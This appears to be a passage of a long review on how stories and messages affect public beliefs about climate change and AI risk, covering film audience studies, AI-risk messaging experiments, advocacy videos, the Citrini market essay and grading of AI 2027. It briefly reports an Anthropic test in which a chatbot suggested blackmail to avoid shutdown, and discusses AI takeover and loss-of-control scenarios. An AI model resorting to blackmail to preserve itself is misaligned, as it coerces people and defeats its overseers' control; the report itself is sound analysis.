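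In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later article about his study of the film, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers expected more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. The film still appeared to affect people's views after he controlled for their politics and background. The original paper, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), adds that both viewers and non-viewers were more often concerned about global warming than actively worried about it, which may help to explain why Americans ranked it low among the country's problems. Leiserowitz also ran a survey four months after the release to look for lasting effects, but his article doesn't give the results.

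Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have an impact "at scale", but only about 10% of Americans saw this one in cinemas. If it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it raised national concern by about one point. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose by 10 points between 2004 and 2006. The film's direct effect on viewers can explain very little of that rise.

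*The Day After Tomorrow* may have had a larger effect through the news. A column on Big Think argues that political films mostly attract people who already agree with them and have their main influence through the press coverage they generate. The film produced far more coverage of global warming than a major scientific report on the subject. This would fit what happened with *The Day After*, when the views of people who never saw the film changed as well.

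### More worried and less convinced

Researchers in Germany and Britain questioned cinemagoers on their way in and questioned the same people again on their way out. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) covered 1,118 people in six German cities, and *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) covered 301 people in Norwich, England.

| What viewers thought | Before the film | After the film |
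|---|---|---|
| Germany: global climate change is very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: climate change is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Germany: humanity can still hold climate change back, at least partly | 44.7% | 55.1% |
| Norwich: concern about climate change, from 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's lifetime, from 1 to 8 | 5.55 | 5.32 |

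In both countries, viewers left the film more alarmed but less sure that climate change would happen. Most of the Germans who lost confidence moved only from "very probable" to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%. The average change in Norwich was also small. About 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and the rest did not change. Viewers there also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film was not about.

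Neither survey had a control group. This matters less than usual for the immediate results, because little else is likely to influence viewers during a two-hour film, though answering the same question twice can itself change an answer. Self-selection was weaker than for most political films. Only 5% of the Norwich viewers came because of an interest in the climate or the environment, while 74% had liked the trailer.

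Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more likely. They suggest that viewers thought of climate change as slow warming, saw a sudden ice age, and concluded something like "if this is climate change, I am not so sure it will happen". They admit that this is speculative. But it would explain why the film both raised fear and lowered belief, and it is more plausible because British viewers' opinions shifted in the same direction.

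The doubt also persisted for weeks. About four weeks later, the German researchers interviewed 149 of their viewers by telephone and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. Of the 99 who answered this question every time, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 did so straight after it and 33 a month later. The group was small and made up of people who had volunteered their phone numbers, so the figures are only a rough guide.

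### What viewers believed about the speed

Some viewers came away with wrong ideas. In Leiserowitz's survey, viewers were more likely than other Americans to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. In Germany, the share of viewers who listed cold spells among the most dangerous results of climate change rose by 20 points. In a British study described in Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), Andrew Balmford and colleagues questioned some people before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it were more willing to spend money on reducing emissions but less likely to understand the science.

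But few people seem to have believed the film's timetable. When Reusswig and colleagues asked what viewers had learned, 8% of the answers were that the climate could change faster than expected, which is true. 19% concerned the role of ocean currents, which is also real science, and 15% concerned cold or an ice age. About 79% of the German viewers thought the film exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, and 11% thought it simply showed what scientists had found.

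The Norwich viewers rated the likelihood of sudden climate change as shown in the film at 4.34 out of 8, near the middle of a scale from "absolutely impossible" to "absolutely certain". That is far too high for an ice age in a few days, though some viewers may have been rating abrupt change in general. Eleven of them joined discussion groups a month later, and most dismissed the film's events. One said, "I don't believe any of the timescales." Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if viewers had known how scientific it was.

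Viewers could tell that the film exaggerated, but not by how much, and some of them discounted the true parts along with the false ones. Misjudgments of this kind were more common than expecting an imminent ice age.

### How long the effects last

People in the Norwich groups said their sense of urgency had faded within the month as daily life took over. Those who took action mostly did so by recycling more, which does little to slow climate change, and several wished the film had told them what to do.

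The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from a different film, *The Age of Stupid* (2009), which mixes documentary with scenes of an old man in the ruined world of 2055 asking why people did not save themselves. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, questioned 241 people before and after screenings in Edinburgh, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Straight after the film, they felt more motivated to act and more able to make a difference. Both effects had gone by the follow-up, although some viewers reported changing their behaviour.

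This audience was very unusual. Before the film, 82% were already "very concerned" about climate change, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. When Howell asked viewers directly, 83% said the film had increased their concern, but the share who rated themselves "very concerned" had risen by less than two percentage points. Many were already at the top of the scale, and some may have overstated the film's effect as a way of praising it. People's reports that a story changed their minds are therefore weaker evidence than a measured change in their answers.

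The effects of written stories also seem to fade. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, ran the first controlled experiment on climate fiction, using two very different short stories. Readers were slightly more concerned about climate change immediately afterwards, but within a month the difference was no longer statistically significant, according to Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*. A small effect could have lasted undetected. Schneider-Mayerson concludes that climate stories work only briefly, so the public needs a constant supply of them. Two short stories may also be a poor guide to the effects of a novel that takes a week to read, or of a film that everyone is discussing.

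Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, surveyed 161 Americans who had chosen to read any of 19 works of climate fiction, and found them younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who did not read the genre. Many associated climate change with intensely negative emotions, which he thinks could discourage them from acting on it.

### Does AI have a Hiroshima?

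Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that a story about AI could make people care about an abstract danger, as *The Day After* did. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people remembered the bombing in the Second World War. People engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

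The argument is partly right, but it relies too much on personal memory. The bombing had devastated cities in Europe and Asia, not in the United States, and more than half of the Americans alive in 1983 had been born since the war. Most of them knew Hiroshima from photographs and lessons. The photographs were proof, so even viewers who doubted that a nuclear war would start could not doubt that a nuclear bomb could destroy Kansas City.

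*The Day After Tomorrow* depicted an ice age, which has no precedent in living memory. It still made its viewers more concerned, but it did not convince them that the danger was likely. If the comparison between the two films holds, a story about AI can frighten people without a precedent like Hiroshima, but it may need one to convince them that the danger is likely. Two films that differ in almost everything else are weak evidence for this, but it would be easy to test by asking readers of an AI scenario about likelihood as well as concern.

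Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have depicted hostile machines for decades. They give people something to picture, which can make an event seem more likely, and some of Pew's respondents mentioned them when describing the risks of AI. But people know the films are fiction, so a warning that resembles them may sound like fiction too. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that audiences will put AI takeover in the same category as superhero villains. However, labeling a story as fiction made little difference to its effect on Green and Brock's readers, so *The Terminator* may shape what people expect even though they know it is made up.

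The effect of these films on beliefs about AI is difficult to measure because almost everyone has seen one, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. A survey comparing science fiction fans with other people would have the same problem as the survey of climate fiction readers, who already differed from other people before they read the books. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch a film, but it would measure only the effect of one more film. Brauner and colleagues found that the public doubts many AI scenarios that experts consider likely, which at least suggests that the films have not made people believe every claim about AI.

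The films may also have misled people about what form the danger would take. German cinema-goers who expected slow warming did not start to expect an ice age after seeing one on film, but many became less sure of the danger. Someone who imagines AI risk as an army of robots might react the same way to a scenario in which software in a data centre does research faster than its owners can check it.

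Writers of AI scenarios can base much of the rapid progress they describe on dated test results, whereas the makers of *The Day After Tomorrow* had no evidence for an ice age within days. This helps only if readers can tell the evidence from the guesses, which the Norwich viewers could not do. Otherwise, readers may be as sceptical of a measured trend in AI as they are of an invented plot.

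## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have also tested messages about AI itself, most of them headlines, short articles or slogans. The studies measure different outcomes. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or feel, such as a higher estimate of the danger. Mobilisation is a change in what they do, such as signing a petition. Accurate understanding means their beliefs have moved closer to the truth. A false rumour can persuade and mobilise people while making their beliefs less accurate, so success on one outcome is weak evidence of success on the others.

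### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Such critics fear that dramatic warnings take attention away from biased algorithms and fake images, which need it more.

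*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Most participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines warned of a catastrophe caused by AI, another's described present harms, and a third's described benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

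Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
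| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, though this effect was not significant when people answered on a ten-point scale. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the third row, which narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment.

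This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on people's stated concerns. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate every risk as highly concerning, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

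People rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, which is reasonable, but they rated its impact about the same. This is odd, because losing humanity's future would be far worse than a biased hiring decision. The scale may have left too little room at the top, or people may have been expressing a general unease about AI rather than comparing the outcomes. Either way, a higher rating after reading the headlines does not show that anyone had a clearer idea of what an existential catastrophe would mean.

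### Giving people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested 2,440 American adults to see whether a danger seems more pressing when people hear that it is close, as campaigners often assume. Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

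UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports in its abstract that forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

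A longer account of the study, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself. It reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one. The study's abstract supports the second statement.

The same account adds that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than 2026. The experiment did not test credibility, and the result does not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. Even if all three forecasts had the same small effect, chance alone could make only one of them statistically significant.

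Indifference to the 2026 date is defensible, since Anthropic had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers by March of that year. The experiment also gave different groups three conflicting dates, so if everyone had believed what they read, at least two groups would have been wrong about the date.

### Reading about doomsday

Longer texts can change some opinions a good deal. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They used this "Doomsday" condition to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, because the main experiment concerned a subtler question about wording.

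After reading about catastrophic AI, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers, or on how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they now thought humans were more likely to lose control of AI.

The researchers measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as probable if the text had an effect as if it had none. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than a Bayes factor of 37 would normally mean, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce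 more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about society was the same both times.

In the main experiment, 718 other people read neutral explanations of language models or of systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions that described the software in human terms, for example by mentioning how models "think", and the other half read the same content without such language. The human terms had little or no effect on readers' opinions. A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human, at least after one reading.

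The Doomsday readers did use more human terms when they later described a chatbot conversation in their own words. That would support Morris's worry that stories of doom encourage people to think of AI as having desires. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, slightly smaller than one they call weak elsewhere.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a much larger effect from texts that took about three minutes to read. In his pilot study of 100 people, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks and about 80% said they had become more supportive of regulation. But he had no control group, and 20 of the participants were friends and family. He also asked people how the text had changed their views instead of measuring their views before and after. Such answers can greatly exaggerate the real change,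 as with the audience of *The Age of Stupid*.

Counterarguments can cancel the effect of arguments about AI risk. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automatically written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people by the research group AI Impacts. People who read an argument for existential risk together with a counterargument lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterargument, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. The estimates also depended on whether people entered them in a text box, with a slider or by pressing a button, so many participants probably had no firm view of the risk beforehand.

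### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

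The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

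The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much people had heard about the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The expert row is very weak evidence because its 20% is two people out of ten, and everyone rated their own knowledge. They gave these ratings after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their idea of what counts as "a great deal".

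The audience was unusual. About 180 people chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and the researchers could match answers from only half of them. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume unimpeded development. There was no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and some people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers because they had just listened to him. The paper discusses most of these problems, including the social pressure.

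Kestin and Soares report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence against chance, but politeness would produce the same upward movement as a good argument.

It is harder to say whether the evening made anyone better informed. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates beforehand, but the newcomers' were higher afterwards. The newcomers may have had the most to learn, while the others had already taken the arguments into account, or the experts may have known objections that the newcomers had never heard. Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers take rising confidence as a sign of learning, but a skilled speaker can also make people more confident of something false.

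### Messages that calm people

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues, wanted people to think about biased algorithms in policing and health care, but found that fears of an AI takeover got in the way. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI is not aware or conscious as humans are.

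In a pilot survey by the FrameWorks Institute, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five similar definitions of it and answered the questions again. Their understanding improved on average, though only 21% said it had changed. The institute also ran three larger experiments with 7,867 people, comparing the answers of those who read a short message with those of a control group who read nothing. It reports that one of the messages that worked made people less inclined to think of AI as neutral by explaining that biased data produce biased results. The definition alone did not do this.

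The calming effect was clearest in interviews and in focus groups with 36 people. Some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could take over seemed reassured when they learned that it is not conscious and began to talk about it as a tool that people control.

Their reassurance rests on a mistake, because a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control. The pattern-finding definition is accurate, though incomplete, and may well help people understand bias. But if it leads them to dismiss loss of control, it makes them calmer without making them better informed about that risk.

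The FrameWorks Institute's choice of which answers to count as correct also raises problems. Its surveys treated agreement with "AI can develop a consciousness" as a misconception, although the statement is about what AI could become and nobody can yet prove it false. The large experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, according to the methods supplement to the institute's advice, so the first participants answered before ChatGPT was released. It was easier then to mark "AI does not need human input" as wrong than it is now, when agents work for hours without supervision.

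### Which message would make people act?

AI came low in Seismic's unprompted ranking of public problems, and Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not raised it. The first is terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend themselves by holding more firmly to their existing beliefs and avoiding the subject. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore attract their attention and then make them turn away. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, which could make a scenario of rapid progress feel unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life, which warnings about an AI takeover rarely do.

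A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 aimed to find out which subjects would move people to act. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

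Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices show which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them work, because some would rank first even if all 18 were useless. The study did not measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular sentence can lower the score of a whole theme. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two messages on that theme scored about average.

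The test did not examine the three psychological reasons, and some of its results fit them poorly. If people reject messages that remind them of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, yet they came third. The self-reference effect fits better, since jobs and children are part of people's own lives. But people may also have found existential risk unconvincing because they thought it unlikely. If so, relating it to their own lives would not have helped much.

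The researchers have a professional interest in the result. Two of the four work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. In an earlier survey, Seismic had identified jobs and relationships, including children's, as promising themes. The ranking may still be right, but a test by people with no strategy to defend would be stronger evidence.

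### Paid video

Groups that warn of human extinction from AI have increasingly turned to online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, for people who already had an audience, including some who had made videos about romance novels or climate change. At least 60% of what they posted during the fellowship had to be about AI's impact on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

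Paying established creators increases reach. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

However, a view count doesn't show whether people watched to the end, let alone whether they changed their minds. Hank Green, whose SciShow episode helped to promote the cause, told the newspaper that he takes several views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

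Competition for views can also reduce accuracy. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. A viewer who remembers only the title may think a chatbot tried to kill someone, when the events took place in a test set up by researchers.

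*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a randomised trial scheduled for 16–27 June 2026, assigns people to one of three video conditions. Its main outcomes are their views on jobs, income, inequality and regulation, and whether they sign up to improve their skills. The sign-up measure is useful because it records a choice and not just an opinion, but none of these outcomes measures the videos' effect on beliefs about extinction.

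### No trial of a full scenario

No published experiment appears to have measured people's beliefs before and after they read a complete scenario such as *AI 2027*. The nearest attempts used short texts. One of Wilson's four readings was a story about a gradual loss of control, and its readers reported the largest increases in concern. Only about 25 people read each text, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Still, this result is a small reason to doubt that gradual loss of control can't make an effective story.

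Another pilot, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, recruited 42 people from a chat channel connected to the forum LessWrong, where AI risk is a constant topic. All of them estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in four ways, and about half first read a short description of an invented crisis. Reading it may have raised their estimates, although one might expect a story about conflict to lower them. The group was much too small and unusual to show how the public would react.

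No experiment supports claims that *AI 2027* made the public aware of AI risk or frightened people needlessly. A full scenario contains evidence, a plot and extensive detail, and experiments with a few headlines can't show how these together affect someone who reads for an hour or more.

### Extinction or everyday harms?

Campaigners concerned about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about what to tell the public. Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with AI's effects on jobs and children. They argue that politicians act on problems that voters rank highly, and that industry lobbyists will shape the law on any problem that voters ignore. In their view, public demand for action based on people's own concerns about AI can support laws that also reduce the catastrophic risks.

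Others want to state the worst outcome plainly. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded Palisade Research, told the fellows in Berkeley that he tries out explanations on strangers in bars and airports. Technical terms mean nothing to them, he said, but when he says "I think we might all die", they want to hear more.

In the experiments, people who read catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, and people who read the Doomsday articles became more negative about AI. These results give some support to the view that warnings can persuade people, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Some readers may have disengaged, but on average opinion shifted in the direction of the warning.

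People who prefer messages about everyday harms can fairly object that moving opinion slightly is not enough. Most Americans already say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, but few treat it as a priority, and a warning that turns "somewhat concerned" into "very concerned" may have no effect on how anyone votes. The same objection applies to messages about everyday harms. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, warnings about jobs raised concern without raising support for any of the policies. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may rank as the most compelling subject and still be a poor way to get people to write to their representative.

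The two approaches may also lead people to support different laws. A parent worried about chatbots might support age checks, and a worker worried about automation might support retraining, but neither policy would stop a company from building a system it could not control. Some measures, such as independent testing before release, could serve both purposes. The everyday approach depends on concern about everyday harms spreading to loss of control, but none of these experiments tested whether messages about jobs or children increase support for limits on the most powerful systems.

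In practice, campaigners often mix the two. Some videos funded by groups that fear extinction never mention it, and instead cover the speed of progress or the strange behaviour of existing systems. The Future of Life Institute has also won support from labour unions, a conservative think tank and politicians of both parties for a declaration about keeping humans in charge of AI. Many signatories do not share the institute's worst fears. The Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI. Its president, Merve Hickok, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings came from the public, so they cannot be used to test her claim, which is about policymakers.

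In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) argues that safety researchers fail to convince people because they do not sound as if they believe what they are saying. He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in what Wennerberg hears as the tone of a fun fact. Protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates may seem mad, he writes, but nobody doubts that they mean it. He may be right about how people judge a speaker, but distress shows only that the speaker is sincere. A listener who wants to know how large the risk is will learn more from a calm estimate with reasons. If a campaigner fears extinction but talks only about jobs, listeners who later discover this may wonder what else they were not told, even if the harm to workers is real.

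## How AI scenarios were received and how accurate they have been

*AI 2027* reached far more people than think-tank reports usually do. In the first weeks after its release in April 2025, almost a million people visited its website and 166,000 watched two of its authors on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Nobody knows how many of the website's visitors finished the story. The team also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show.

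Its best-known reader is the American vice president, JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it, a fact Pearl notes with some alarm. In the same interview, Vance worried that a pause in AI development would help China. Some supporters of a pause took this as a sign that the scenario had failed, while others were glad that a vice president had discussed the idea at all.

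People in government also read later scenarios. Pearl cites a report in the *Guardian* that members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031* and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats.

### The Citrini essay and the fall in share prices

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with the investor Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026). The preface, reproduced in OODAloop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". According to FXStreet's *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026), the essay received more than 22 million views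 on the social network X.

American share prices fell the next day. PBS reported that the Dow Jones index lost 822 points, or about 1.7%, and the S&P 500 lost about 1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

The fall had other likely causes. This was the first day of trading since President Trump had announced a 15% tariff on most imports, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier tariffs. Zahn (2026), in *Dow closes down more than 800 points after Trump ratchets up tariffs*, gave the new tariff as the main reason for the fall. IBM's shares also fell 13%, which *Stock Market Update* attributed to news that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. The Dow gives more weight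 to companies with higher share prices, so IBM alone accounted for roughly 200 of the 822 points lost.

Investors had also been selling shares over AI for weeks. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the essay appeared, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm. The index fell less after the essay. Westbrook (2026), in *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral*, reported that American software shares had fallen 24% since the start of the year. A fund that tracks such shares lost 4.7% on the Monday after the essay appeared, so most of the year's fall had come earlier.

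Researchers usually try to isolate the effect of news with an event study, which estimates how a share would normally have moved with the market and attributes any difference to the news. This works badly when several pieces of news arrive together. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined a different AI event on 24 February and counted returns from the day before to the day after, a period that includes Monday 23 February, when investors were reacting to Citrini, IBM and the tariffs. Minute-by-minute prices would not help much, because the essay and the tariff news both came out before trading opened. A better test would compare companies named in the essay, such as the delivery firm DoorDash, with similar companies it left out.

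Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the Dow's 822-point fall the essay caused. It probably contributed, especially in the industries it described, but the claim that it wiped 800 points off the index goes well beyond the evidence. Fortune (2026) quotes the *Financial Times*, which described "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall".

A fall in prices also doesn't show that investors believed the story. A trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell because they expect others to. The economist Paul Krugman rejected the essay's economics but accepted that it might have moved the market. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he argues that if AI makes some industries much more productive, prices there will fall and people will have more to spend elsewhere. Streaming, for example, destroyed video rental shops without causing a recession. He makes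 an exception for cases where the losers are deep in debt and have to cut their spending sharply, but he sees no evidence of this. The essay he criticizes does describe mortgage and loan defaults, so the dispute is about how likely they are.

Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he says panicked thousands of Americans who were already on edge. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and accounts of this episode may be exaggerated too.

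### How readers misunderstood "2027"

Newspapers often treated the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. The *New York Times* introduced *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) with the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later.

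Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, even though there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The first three years add up to 50%, so half the probability falls after 2029 and the median is the end of 2029.

A journalist who confuses the two figures might write down "2027" one year and "the end of 2029" the next. The forecaster would then appear to have pushed back their AGI estimate by more than two years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

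Several newspapers made a version of this mistake when AI Futures Project updated its forecasts around the end of 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* that compared the old mode, 2027, with newer medians or model results. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast based on his co-author Eli Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but starting the comparison at 2027 overstated the change by a year.

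The authors share the blame because they chose the title and, as they concede, did not report their old medians or their new mode prominently. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. It moved to 2028 only two months before publication, when the scenario was nearly finished.

### How accurate the predictions have been

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated how quickly each measure had moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put overall progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, they revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

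| Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by the middle of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 74.5%, up from 72% when the authors wrote |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |
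| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but almost half of those predictions concern computing power. The grade for METR's time horizon also depends on which forecast is used. The time horizon was slightly ahead of a typical path from the authors' own model, but it was moving at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

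Authors who assess their own predictions also have to decide what counts as correct. The scenario said that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample, but note that they had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. They also admit that some of their correct predictions were easy because they described things that were already true.

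The grade can be turned into dates:

actual date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

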